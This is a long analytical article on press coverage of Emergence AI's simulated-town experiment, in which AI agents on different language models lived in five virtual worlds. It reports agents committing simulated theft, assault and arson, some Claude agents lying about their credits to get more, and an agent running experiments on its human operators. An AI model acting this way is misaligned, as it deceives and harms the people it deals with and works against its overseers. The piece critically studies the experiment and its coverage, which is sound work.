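# How the media covered Emergence AI's virtual town experiment

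## The experiment and what Emergence AI reported on 14 May 2026

Emergence World is a simulated town whose residents are AI agents. Each agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself, using tools its operators supply. The New York company Emergence AI built the town, and in spring 2026 it ran five copies side by side, with ten agents in each, for up to 15 days. One copy stayed orderly, while in two others every agent died in the simulation within a week.

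Emergence AI published these results on 14 May 2026. Its press log, *Emergence coverage*, lists 47 pieces about the study. Some outlets treated the study as a ranking of AI models, and some moved from the simulated town to discussing drones and weapons. Whether those readings are justified depends on details of the setup that are easily left out in retelling.

The first account was *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The company's *Team Blogs* page credits it to Deepak Akkil, Ravi Kokku, Aditya Vempaty and Satya Nitta. In June, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) published a longer paper under the same title. It includes the agents' instructions and the wording of the tools, which the May post had only summarised.

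### How the town worked

Each of the five copies, or worlds, had the same map, rules, and ten characters with the same jobs. The company changed only the language model behind the agents. Four were single-model worlds, in which all ten agents ran on one model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth, the mixed-model world, had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

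The town had more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its weather followed New York City's, and the agents could read live news and search the internet. They had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, trading and voting, and several kinds of memory that lasted from day to day. They could pass laws at the town hall with 70% approval, and could also vote to remove an agent from the simulation permanently.

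The town had no goal, but the agents had to stay alive. Each had an energy level that fell constantly, and the instructions included a warning in capitals that an agent would die if the level reached zero. Recharging cost "ComputeCredits", the town's currency. Every agent started with three. To get more, it could ask for a gift, steal, or pitch its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant.

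The agents' listed tools included stealing, punching, intimidating and setting fire to a building. The rules forbade such acts, but the instructions also gave agents reasons to commit them. Besides energy, each agent had to keep up a level of "Influence", which it could do by winning votes, writing good blog posts, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts. The instructions listed punching and intimidation among these acts, alongside hugging and kissing, but the next sentence called physical violence criminal. The description of the arson tool called arson an extreme criminal act and then told the model to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance for playing a character than a prohibition. Akkil and colleagues write that they included the tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

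Some of the job descriptions also encouraged aggressive behaviour. The May post lists one of the ten roles simply as "conflict mediator", but in the full instructions this character, Anchor, is told to manufacture "productive conflict", and physical confrontations are among the suggested means. The intelligence specialist, Blackbox, is told to "take what you can". The resource strategist, Flora, may use credits to destabilise rivals.

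Emergence AI's May post listed explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding. In the June paper, the warnings against violence and theft appear in the general instructions, next to the passages that introduce those acts, and the warning against arson appears in the description of the arson tool. The town's five founding articles cover voting, contribution, identity and credits, and do not ban violence, theft or arson. Only a vote by the agents could enforce the bans. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a report to the town's police had no effect.

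The agents' instructions described and explained forbidden options, and in places recommended them. Choosing one carried no fixed penalty. The agents therefore did not have to invent crime or get past a barrier to commit it. The experiment measured how often different models chose a forbidden option under these conditions, which is reasonable to measure but is a much narrower question than whether AI agents turn violent when left alone.

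### What happened in the five worlds

The May post gives these results. A simulated crime is an action that the platform logged as breaking the town's rules, such as theft, assault or arson. The last column is calculated by division.

| World | Simulated crimes | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Duration | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days | 45.5 |
| Mixed-model | 352 | 3 | 15 days | 23.5 |
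| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | about 4 days | 45.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | within 7 days | about 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days | 0 |

Gemini's world had 683 simulated crimes in 15 days, or about 45.5 a day. Grok's had 183 in 4 days, or about 45.8 a day. Gemini's total was nearly four times Grok's mainly because Gemini's agents survived longer.

That average is also of limited use. The company says only that Grok's run lasted "about" four days, and at five days the average would drop to 37. Grok's agents were also dying, so for at least part of the time fewer of them were contributing to the daily count, while all ten agents in Gemini's world survived.

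The timing of the violations differed too. Akkil and colleagues had another language model go through all 70,489 logged actions and flag anything that looked like a violation. Its counts are higher than the official ones because it also flagged failed attempts and mentions of a crime, but they are broken down by day. Over the first five dates, it flagged more than twice as many violations in Grok's world as in Gemini's, 399 against 167. Gemini's daily count then rose, passing 100 on four later dates and peaking at 124 on the last day. The curve of completed crimes is smoother, and the paper describes it as nearly linear. Violations made up a larger share of actions in Gemini's world, at 5.3% against 4.6% in Grok's.

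Most of Gemini's total was fighting. Tech Monitor, a trade outlet that covered the launch, gave the company's breakdown as 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons. In the GPT-5-mini world, almost no agents broke a rule, but they all died because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

Only the Claude world came out well, with no crimes and no deaths. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In the May post, Emergence AI called this a "rubber-stamp dynamic", with high participation and little meaningful dissent. The instructions had told every agent to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, so the Claude agents did not follow them especially well on this point.

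The count of "zero crimes" reported for the Claude world in May included only completed punches, thefts and arsons, not lies. For the June paper, the company checked suspected lies against the town's records and confirmed the most in the Claude world. On 18 occasions, an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none, when the ledger showed that it had some. The 18 cases came from a handful of episodes, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five.

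### Claude agents in mixed company

Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but did in the mixed-model world, a finding Emergence AI put first among its implications. The company calls this normative drift, meaning that agents adopt the rule-breaking habits of those around them. It wrote in the May post that safety is "not a static model property but an ecosystem property", and that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers in order to compete or survive. Akkil later described the mechanism in *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), an article in the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, as a kind of cascade in which an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crime spreads in the same way.

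The May post didn't say how many crimes the Claude agents committed, but the June paper reports three out of 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice.

This is weak support for the idea of learned norms. Kade did not commit arson or target bystanders. Akkil and colleagues call the behaviour "retaliatory", and retaliation needs only a provocation, which never occurred in the all-Claude world. The numbers are also too small to be reliable evidence. Kade's counterpart in the all-Claude world committed no offences in 1,826 actions, but at Kade's rate in the mixed world, only one or two would be expected.

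The drift in the other direction was much larger. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed-model world. The paper attributes this drop to the restraining influence of better-behaved neighbours. It is the company's best evidence that surroundings matter as much as it believes, but the May post did not mention it.

The underlying model does not fully explain how many crimes an agent committed, either. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper counts in the mixed-model world. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, had instructions to manufacture conflict but committed only three. Flora and Mira are also the pair in the story of Mira's self-deletion, in which Mira voted for its own removal from the simulation.

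That total of 237 is lower than the 352 in the May post, and Akkil and colleagues do not explain why. The two totals may come from different runs or include different acts. Press reports from May give the 352 figure.

### Caveats and conclusions

Emergence AI said in the May post that it had run each configuration several times. The specific numbers varied between runs, but the general character of each world stayed the same, and the published figures came from "one representative run". The company also said it was not presenting its observations as "causal claims about the underlying models".

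The first limit means that 683 and 183 are single observations. Another run of the Gemini world might have ended at 500 or 900, and readers of the post could not tell because the company did not publish the spread. The June paper goes further, stating that the study does not rank models. It adds that the company chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants to save money, and that flagship models might behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits that description less well than the other three models because it is the middle tier of Anthropic's range, not the cheapest.

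The second limit is stricter than what the company has said in conversation. Nitta, then its chief executive, told Mishra in an interview for the business outlet Verdict that the design gave "a strong basis" for saying the model had played a major role, though he conceded that prompts, memory, tools and incentives also matter. He has a case on the narrow point, because if only the model changes and the worlds reliably differ, the model made a difference in that town under those instructions. The experiment does not address how the same models would behave under other instructions.

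Emergence AI also made much bolder claims in the same post. It wrote that agent societies hit "tipping points" at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses, rather than decaying gradually, so monitoring and intervening may be too slow. It based its claim of a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability on the Gemini world, which was both the most inventive and the most violent. It also wrote that agents find ways around their guardrails over long periods, and that there "appears to be no reliable way" to constrain this fully by purely neural means, that is, by training language models to behave. It therefore concluded that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of future autonomous systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system cannot leave the limits set for it.

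These conclusions go further than the data support. Crime in the Gemini world rose almost linearly over 15 days, which is not a tipping point. The June paper also weakens the warning about monitoring, because the worlds had visibly separated within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that early warning is "a tractable target". An agent that uses an arson tool from its own list has not bypassed a guardrail.

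The largest gap is that the experiment did not test the proposed remedy, formally verified limits. No world in the study had such limits, or any automatic enforcement of the bans on violence, theft and arson, so there is no comparison between a town with this protection and a town without it. Software that blocks arson would presumably prevent arson, but that would be just as true if every model had behaved like Claude. It also does not depend on the premise that training can never suffice, which a study of four models under one set of instructions cannot establish.

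### What Emergence AI sells

Emergence AI offers businesses the kind of system its post calls for. On its home page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, the company advertises "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks" and describes work with semiconductor companies. On a second page, *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*, it presents control as the defining challenge in computing and "verified autonomy" as its answer. Nitta told Mishra about first pilots in chip design and manufacturing that use what he calls a "neuroformal" approach, which combines neural networks with formal methods.

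The business plan predates the published results. In March 2026, two months before the post, the company announced a research laboratory in India. The laboratory aims to deploy "verification-first systems" in semiconductors and corporate data processing within five years, according to its page, *Building Verified Autonomous Systems for Mission-Critical AI*.

None of this makes the counts wrong. The company released its logs and instructions, and several of the facts that weaken its story come from its own paper. But in the May post, it moves from a frightening simulation to a general remedy without mentioning that it offers that remedy. Tech Monitor at least told its readers that Emergence builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Reporters who passed on the call for formal verification along with the crime figures were relaying a sales argument as well as data, whether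 or not the argument is correct.

### Framing

Media researchers use the term "framing" for the choices that turn such material into a story. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting certain parts of a subject and giving them more "salience", which means making them easier to notice, understand or remember. These choices favour one reading of the subject over others, and what a writer leaves out can matter as much as what they include. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a frame need not do all four. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

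Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how strongly framing can affect choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

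In its May post, Emergence AI presents the problem as agents that drift over time and the cause as reliance on language models alone. It judges the agents' behavior in the language of crime and proposes formal verification as the remedy. Journalists could adopt this whole frame or keep only the crimes. The results table also supported several different stories. Journalists could call Gemini the worst model for the most crimes, or Grok for the fastest extinction. They could also write about survival, since nobody died in Gemini's violent town while GPT-5-mini's peaceful one died out.

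## The first three days: Channel 4 News, Unilad Tech, Modernity and ZeroHedge

Outlets began copying each other's accounts of the study on the day it came out. Emergence AI dated its post 14 May 2026. Channel 4 News, a British television news programme, summarised the study in a short post on X at 13:18 UTC that day, according to the time encoded in the post's number. The same day, modernity.news, a site that collects donations through the page of the commentator Paul Joseph Watson, published "AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh*t" (2026), with Channel 4's post embedded near the top. Unilad Tech, the technology site of a British entertainment publisher, followed on 15 May and credited Channel 4. At 21:45 US Eastern time that evening (already 16 May in Britain), ZeroHedge (2026), an American blog on finance and politics, republished Modernity's article in full under the same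 headline.

Modernity also linked to the company's post and took its voting figures from there. But some of its most vivid details are in neither the company's post nor Channel 4's: the names of the burned buildings, a farewell message between two agents, and an "Agent Removal Act". Modernity gave no source for these details or for two quotations from Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive. The Guardian published an article on the study the same day, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, credits The Guardian for the removal act. The Guardian is therefore the most likely source for Modernity too, though the company may have told several outlets the same things. Channel 4 must also have had a source besides the company's post, because it mentioned what researchers "describe as a romantic partnership", a description that isn't in the post.

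Unilad Tech took its lead from Channel 4 but probably had at least one other source. Its article includes six research questions that match the six on the project's GitHub page, among them whether agents keep to a coherent strategy over 15 days and whether a mixed society does better than one built on a single model. Judging by its text, ZeroHedge added no information of its own.

Republishing is common, including on large news portals. For this study, Yahoo carried a report from Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, and MSN carried one from Verdict.

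### Ten agents, alone, in one town

Channel 4 wrote that the experiment "left 10 AI agents alone in a virtual town for 15 days". Unilad Tech used nearly the same words in its headline, and Modernity in its first sentence. A week later, the security company Malwarebytes also opened its article, *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), with ten agents left alone. Further down, it explained that there were five worlds with ten agents in each.

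There were fifty agents in five towns, and the experiment was designed to compare the towns. Agents on one model committed hundreds of crimes, while agents on another committed none. Describing only one town hides that difference and makes it seem that AI agents in general wrote laws, fell in love and set fires. Modernity later described several worlds, but someone who read only the opening would think that all ten residents of a single town had run wild.

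Channel 4's next two sentences were "They wrote laws. They broke them." Modernity put it more strongly, saying that agents drafted their own laws and then "promptly violated them". The record doesn't support that very well. Akkil and colleagues count 32 articles that the Claude world added to its constitution, by far the most of any world, and that world had no recorded cases of the acts the company counted as crimes. The mixed-model world added 15 articles, the Gemini world 12 and the GPT-5-mini world none. The Grok world, where agents turned violent fastest, also added none, so its agents had no laws of their own to break.

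Those acts were also crimes under the company's instructions, not under laws the agents had written. Agents in the Gemini or mixed-model world may well have broken laws they had voted for, but the company published no count of that, and its post gave Channel 4 or Modernity no basis for saying it happened "promptly".

"Alone" is fairer, since no person steered the agents during the run, as far as the company reports. But the town also had four background agents that the residents could not see. One handled proposals at the town hall and carried out those that passed, one wrote a daily newspaper, one rejected sloppy blog posts and one checked code.

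It would be unfair to expect all of this from a post on X, where Channel 4 had room for only a few sentences, and each of them corresponds to something that happened in one of the worlds. The problem is that outlets with room for a full article still opened with the compressed version. In Entman's terms, Channel 4 defined a problem, agents that break rules, and presented it as a current one by extending it to drones and weapons. As Modernity reproduced it, the post gives no cause or remedy. It also contains no words of condemnation, and only the order of events suggests a moral judgment: a romance, then a fire, then a deletion.

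### Unilad Tech's headline and its figures

Unilad Tech's headline called the experiment "unhinged" and its results "very disturbing". The headline put "unhinged" in quotation marks, which usually means that someone connected with the story used the word, but neither "unhinged" nor "disturbing" appears in Emergence AI's post. The experiment was an orderly comparison, so the headline writer presumably meant that the agents were unhinged.

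The article is mostly figures and is calmer than its headline, which describes the whole study in terms of its worst towns. According to the figures, one town finished with no crimes and no deaths, a result that is hard to find disturbing.

Two of the statements about the figures are wrong or misleading. One is Unilad Tech's statement that each world had "10 models", which should have been ten agents. Newcomers can easily confuse the two because people call both "AI", but if a town had ten models, nobody could say which one was responsible for what.

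The article also said Grok's agents were on pace to "soar past" Gemini's total had they lived. At their average rate, they would have reached about 686 crimes in 15 days, about the same as Gemini's 683. "Soar past" was therefore an overstatement, though their early lead would have made "on pace to overtake" defensible.

This frame is lopsided. The headline contains a moral judgment, and the figures show the problem. Because the figures are broken down by model, they also suggest that differences between the companies' models are the cause, but they come with no argument for this and don't point to a remedy.

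### Modernity and ZeroHedge

Modernity's headline describes the bots as going "apesh*t" and "prompting concerns", but its article names nobody who was concerned. It quotes only Nitta about the study, and he was explaining his own company's results.

The body of the article describes the platform accurately and fairly fully. It states that the rules prohibited theft and violence but that the tools still included arson, which several longer articles left out. Its account of the Claude world is correct, including the 332 votes, but it gives no crime total for any other world. It describes Gemini's 683 crimes only as "elevated disorder" and omits the nearly crime-free GPT-5-mini world, which, along with Claude's, fits the headline worst.

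Modernity follows the farewell message between the two agents with a one-word paragraph, "Creepy". Further down, it places the study among other AI stories: a platform on which bots hire humans, an agent that built itself a face while its owner slept, British teenagers who use chatbots for therapy, a prediction by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that AI will soon produce 90% of the world's knowledge, and Chinese AI "infiltration" of American technology. These stories are unrelated to a Gemini agent setting fire to a simulated pier, but they make the experiment look like one instance of a general menace.

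Modernity does offer causes for the behaviour, in two quotations from Nitta. One is the underlying model, and the other is long-running autonomy, in which the agents' thinking gets "so convoluted" that they ignore their guiding principles. The study gives the first reasonable support, but the second fits the Grok world badly. In the log excerpt that Akkil and colleagues print, the agent Blackbox punched the agent Anchor within hours of the start, and five agents had broken rules by the end of the first day, which left little time for their thinking to become convoluted. The Claude agents ran for 15 days and committed no recorded crimes. Long-running autonomy might explain the Gemini world, where the violence built up, but Modernity presented it as an explanation of the whole experiment.

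This article fills all four of Entman's functions. It contains a problem (agents out of control), a cause (the model, or time), a moral judgment ("Creepy" and the headline) and, in its last sentence, the outline of a remedy, with a reference to new urgency for "verification, governance, and safety architectures". That phrase is close to Emergence AI's own conclusion. Modernity ended up repeating the company's pitch without mentioning that Emergence AI sells such systems.

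ZeroHedge republished the Modernity article with the same framing, and even kept Modernity's appeal for donations. This brought the article a second audience and gave other sites a second URL to copy it from.

### Decrypt's version

Decrypt also put arson and crime in its headline, "AI Agents Turn to Digital Arson, Crime in Shared Virtual World: Study", but identified the setting as virtual and the source as a study. Its article led with the research and with Emergence AI's argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. The company opens its post with that argument, which is that most tests of agents are like exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours, while the behaviour that matters in real use may take weeks to develop.

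This presents the crimes as evidence of a problem with testing, caused by tests that are too short, and implies that longer ones are the remedy. A reader can disagree with that more easily than with "very disturbing".

It is still the company's framing, and the study supports it only in part, because the long runs were revealing mainly for models that started with fewer violations. A one-day test would have caught Grok's agents fighting but revealed much less about Gemini's. The language model that Akkil and colleagues used to detect violations flagged 14 in Gemini's world on the first date and 51 in Grok's. Gemini's count climbed only later, and Kade's three offences also came late.

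### Mira and Flora

Nearly every outlet covered the story of two agents, Mira and Flora, but most gave only parts of it. By 15 May it had reached Brazil, where Olhar Digital's headline described the pair falling in love and committing crimes and even "digital suicide". The fullest chronology is in a Chinese essay that the technology site Huxiu republished in June as *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026). The essay gives no source for its day-by-day account, so its dates may not be reliable.

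Both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Mira was the town's behaviour analyst and Flora its resource strategist. They labelled each other romantic partners and shared memories through a tool the platform provided. On the fourth day, according to Huxiu, a change in economic policy left three other agents without energy, and they died. Mira described the deaths as a successful purge. On the fifth day Flora burned the town hall and the library, and Mira burned the police station. The two then controlled the town through arson, theft and violence until the remaining agents drafted a law to expel them. Mira and Flora's relationship was also breaking down. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, as Akkil and colleagues quoted it in May, it called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Its last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive."

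Modernity gives a different list of fires: the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower. Both lists could be right, because there were many fires. In the June paper, Akkil and colleagues attribute 25 arsons to Mira. For Flora, they give 28 in a table and 56 in a narrative appendix, and do not explain the difference. In the appendix, Flora burns three buildings on the fourth day and twelve on the twelfth.

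"Torched" makes the fires in this town sound more permanent than they were. According to the tool's description, a building burns for four hours, and nobody can enter it during that time. Flora burned the library twice, so the first fire probably didn't destroy it.

The platform's design also encouraged the romance. It offered agents 20 relationship labels, including "romantic_partner". The instructions told every agent, in capitals, to use physical interactions, and named hugging, kissing and flirting. An agent that felt strongly about someone was told to "SHOW it". Once an agent had chosen a label, the platform repeated it in that agent's instructions at every turn, along with a level of trust and a summary of past dealings. This helps a relationship last for days without requiring the agents to have feelings. The Czech site alphai.cz (2026) wrote that the two became a couple "without any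 instruction", which is true only in the sense that nobody told these two agents to pair up.

Some of the emotion came from the outlets. Malwarebytes wrote that Mira voted for its deletion "when the guilt set in", and ThePrint wrote that Mira was sad and decided to commit suicide. The diary line that the company published sounds philosophical and expresses neither guilt nor sadness. Other entries may be more emotional, and the logs must contain many moods, because the agents had to end every turn by naming theirs in two or three words. But a compulsory mood field doesn't give much evidence about an agent's inner life. The label "AI Bonnie and Clyde", which Malwarebytes attributes to The Guardian, suggests lovers on a crime spree. That fits the fires better than the ending, in which other residents called a vote on deleting one of the pair and that agent agreed with them.

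Mira's instructions as behaviour analyst were to run social experiments, set up trust tests, spread "strategic information" and work towards a model accurate enough to "engineer specific outcomes". Emergence AI reported as a separate discovery that Mira had begun treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether billboard posts could change their perceptions. Modernity described this as agents "testing simulation boundaries". Experimenting on the operators was a striking extension of the role, but Mira's instructions already called for experiments on those around it.

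#### Which world was it?

Modernity called Mira and Flora "Gemini-powered" but did not say which town they lived in. Malwarebytes and alphai.cz put them in the Gemini world, while Huxiu put them in the mixed-model world. Malwarebytes also counted self-deletion among the Gemini world's 683 crimes, but Emergence AI did not.

The mistake is easy to make because Emergence AI did not say in its post which world the story came from. All five worlds had a Mira and a Flora, and in two of them both agents ran on Gemini.

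The June paper's figures point almost conclusively to the mixed-model world. An agent could leave a town only by running out of energy or losing a vote. The Gemini world began and ended with ten agents and added none, so nobody can have been voted out of it, whereas the mixed-model world lost seven. The daily figures for the mixed-model world also fit. Flora and Mira committed about nine tenths of the crimes there, and something had evidently stopped the main offenders, because flagged violations fell from 61 on 11 April to 34 on the 12th, and then to one and two on the last two dates.

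The story could still come from one of the runs whose figures the company did not publish. Nothing suggests this, but the May post does not rule it out.

The story took place in the mixed-model world, where the two agents lived among Claude, Grok and GPT-5-mini agents. According to Huxiu, their neighbours organised the expulsion. The story would show how Gemini agents behave among themselves only if it had happened in the Gemini world. Headlines about Gemini's town of lovers and arsonists combine the crime total from the Gemini world, which was the most violent, with events from the mixed-model world.

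#### Which rule was it?

Modernity published two incompatible accounts of the vote. According to its introduction, Mira voted for its own deletion "after hallucinating an entirely new rule" (hallucinating is the usual term for a language model stating something false as fact). But according to a later passage, Mira voted under a drafted "Agent Removal Act". Channel 4's post, as embedded by Modernity, cuts off after "based on a rule it had", before the word that would show whether the hallucination claim came from Channel 4.

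The drafted act is much more plausible. ThePrint, citing The Guardian, says other agents wrote it because the pair's behaviour worried them. The platform also let agents vote a resident out, and the background agent at the town hall would carry out the decision. A rule that existed only in Mira's text would not have removed anybody. Emergence AI's phrase "the decisive vote" also implies that others were voting. In a town of five, for example, the 70% threshold requires four votes, so if three other agents vote for a removal, the target's own vote can decide it.

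Still, the hallucinated version is not absurd, because Akkil and colleagues found agents in the mixed-model world asserting rules that did not exist. Flora, for example, once announced that "Article 15" was active when the town had rejected it. These are guesses, but someone may have confused a similar episode with Mira's vote, or heard that the agents had made up a rule and taken "made up" to mean hallucinated.

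The act's name is less certain than its existence, because the name appears in neither the May post nor the June paper. A version of the project's GitHub page that predates the paper links to a replay of each world and lists a record of every tool call as "coming soon". That material should include the text of the proposal and the list of votes, but Modernity cited none of it.

Emergence AI seems to have lost interest in the episode. In May it called Mira's vote "a milestone for multi-agent research", but the vote is not in the June paper's appendix of example episodes, which includes lawmaking in the Claude world, the first fights in the Grok world and Kade's thefts in the mixed-model world.

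### How the US government got into the story

News Anarchist, a site that describes its articles as "AI-assisted synthesis", ran a piece under the same headline as Modernity and ZeroHedge, and almost certainly rewrote one of their articles. The piece opens with the claim that the US government "has quietly allowed" AI systems to operate autonomously in controlled environments where they break their own rules.

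A private company ran the experiment on its own platform, without government involvement, and did not need anyone's permission. A section headed "What the Documents Show" does not cite any documents. A commentary box on the same page wrongly credits the work to "Princeton researchers" and calls the story "pure hype", although the article calls the results "genuinely alarming".

Other details came through intact, including the 120 tools, the 332 votes, the pier and the office tower, and the farewell message. This kind of rewriting is hard to spot because many of the particulars would pass a check. The rewrite also resolved Modernity's contradiction the wrong way, dropping the Agent Removal Act and having Mira vote on a rule it had "hallucinated into existence". In News Anarchist's version, the arson also broke rules that Mira and Flora had drafted themselves. This combines Modernity's opening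 line with its later passage on the fires, though neither makes that claim.

The story changed in about two steps before it reached News Anarchist. Channel 4 merged five towns into one, and Modernity linked that town to a wider set of threats and left out its sources. A program or a person asked to find the hidden scandal in Modernity's text would find no culprit, since it doesn't portray Emergence AI or the model makers as villains. News Anarchist blamed the government. Its version may have had few readers and shouldn't be treated as typical of the coverage, but it shows how little of the original report a rewrite needs to keep to look well informed.

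### Thirteen articles, all from the right

Ground News, a service that groups reports of the same event and labels outlets by political leaning, listed 13 articles about the study. Every outlet on the list that it had rated was right-leaning. That isn't enough to conclude that this was a right-wing story or that the rest of the press ignored it.

The count can't show whether coverage of the study leaned right, because the result depends on who or what collected the articles. One collection looks uniformly right-leaning, while the clipping list looks broadly mainstream. The list has more than 40 entries, among them Fortune, The Independent, Euronews, BBC News Brasil and the German daily Tagesspiegel, but it includes neither Modernity nor ZeroHedge. Two of the earliest outlets to cover the study were Channel 4 News and The Guardian, which is not right-leaning. The clipping list also has oddities,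 such as a general explainer about AI agents from the Argentine site Infobae with 25 March in its address, seven weeks before the study came out.

An article count can also include the same text twice when one site republishes another's, as ZeroHedge did with Modernity's, so thirteen articles are not thirteen separate decisions to cover the story. Ground News rates the political leaning of outlets, not individual articles, so a neutral summary on a right-leaning site counts the same as an alarmist one. Its page shows, at most, that right-leaning sites carried the story and that its software grouped those articles together.

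Improve the News' *AI Agents Commit Arson, Crimes in Virtual World Test* (2026), which has the same headline as the Ground News page, also tries to sort the coverage by politics. It sets out two opposing "narratives", but the remedy in both is the kind of product that Emergence AI sells. In the "establishment-critical" one, agents spiral into chaos while the same technology goes into weapons, and the proposed remedy is "hard architectural boundaries outside the agent itself". The "pro-establishment" one praises the experiment as rigorous, and its remedy is "neuroformal" architectures with formally verified limits.

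## From a simulated town to drones and weapons

The most alarming sentence in the early coverage appeared in Modernity, which told readers that the experiment was a simulation, but that "the same AI models" were already flying drones, running infrastructure and going into weapons systems. Modernity credited this to "a report from Channel 4", and ZeroHedge repeated both the sentence and the credit.

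Channel 4's exact wording is unclear because the copy of its X post that Modernity embedded breaks off before any mention of drones. Channel 4 may have written "the same AI models" or just "AI models". The difference matters because the experiment looks relevant to weapons only if militaries use the models that ran the town. Militaries certainly use AI models, but that doesn't establish that they use those ones.

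News Anarchist (2026) repeated the claim but changed "models" to "model families", which is easier to defend. It also called the experiment "a stress test of systems already in operational use", which it was not. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) gave a version of the claim without mentioning Channel 4. It said AI models already control robots, vehicles and drones autonomously and "lock targets in real time on the battlefield", but didn't say which models. It also said all the agents had defied strict rules, although the Claude world had no recorded crimes.

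Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, seems to have made the connection too, but his warning is available only second-hand. Improve the News reports that "one CEO", evidently Nitta, warned that agents could "go rogue" in military contexts and kill innocent people. It quotes only the words "go rogue", so it is unclear how he worded the rest or what kind of military system he meant.

In his interview with Mishra, Nitta discussed only business uses. He said companies "are evaluating" whether to use agents in finance, telecoms, logistics and infrastructure, and "eventually" in physical environments. That is a much weaker claim than "running infrastructure", and Modernity named no power grid or water system run by one of these models.

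Akkil and colleagues do not mention weapons, drones or armed forces in their May post. The closest they come is saying that autonomous systems are moving towards "mission-critical deployments".

### What the military was using

A military could use one of the models that ran the town, another model in the same family (such as a larger or older Claude), or another product from the same company. Reporters mostly name only the company or the model family, so readers can rarely identify the exact model.

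The model's job also matters. It might summarise intelligence, pass a commander's orders to drones, pick targets or steer an aircraft, and by May 2026 language models had advanced much further in some of these jobs than in others.

#### Analysis and planning

US forces were using language models heavily for desk work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.) He did not say which versions of Claude the department had.

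Gemini 3 Flash is the only tested model that the military plausibly uses. The Pentagon runs a general AI portal, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. On 27 April 2026, Bloomberg's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was adding Gemini 3.0 Flash. Stocktwits, a site for investors, reported that the new model was 3.1 Flash, so the match is uncertain. If Bloomberg was right, the model used in the town with 683 simulated crimes was available to military staff 17 days before Emergence AI published its results.

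The portal is mainly an office tool, so this is less alarming than it sounds. DefenseScoop reports that staff use the ChatGPT version, which arrived later, for tasks such as filling in travel forms and responding to contracting opportunities.

Still, people on the portal are building agents quickly. In April, Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that they had built more than 100,000. In May, the War Department announced that 1.3 million people had used the portal and deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. These agents are the closest military counterpart to the town's residents, and their risks depend on which files and systems their builders let them access.

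The military has had more models to choose from since the spring. In the same May announcement, the department listed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not Anthropic. The department did not name any models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August. According to DefenseScoop, the ChatGPT version started on model 5.4, with 5.6 to follow, so it is newer than the GPT-5-mini used in the town.

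#### Turning spoken orders into commands

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", a program that sits between a commander and a group of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the task as translating a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". According to Breaking Defense (2026), an uncrewed vehicle usually needs at least one trained operator to direct it by remote control, while an orchestrator would let one ordinary service member command a whole group in plain English.

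The makers of all four tested models showed an interest in this contest, but in very different roles:

- **OpenAI** joined as a partner of two defence companies. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets.
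- **SpaceX and xAI** reportedly worked together on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.
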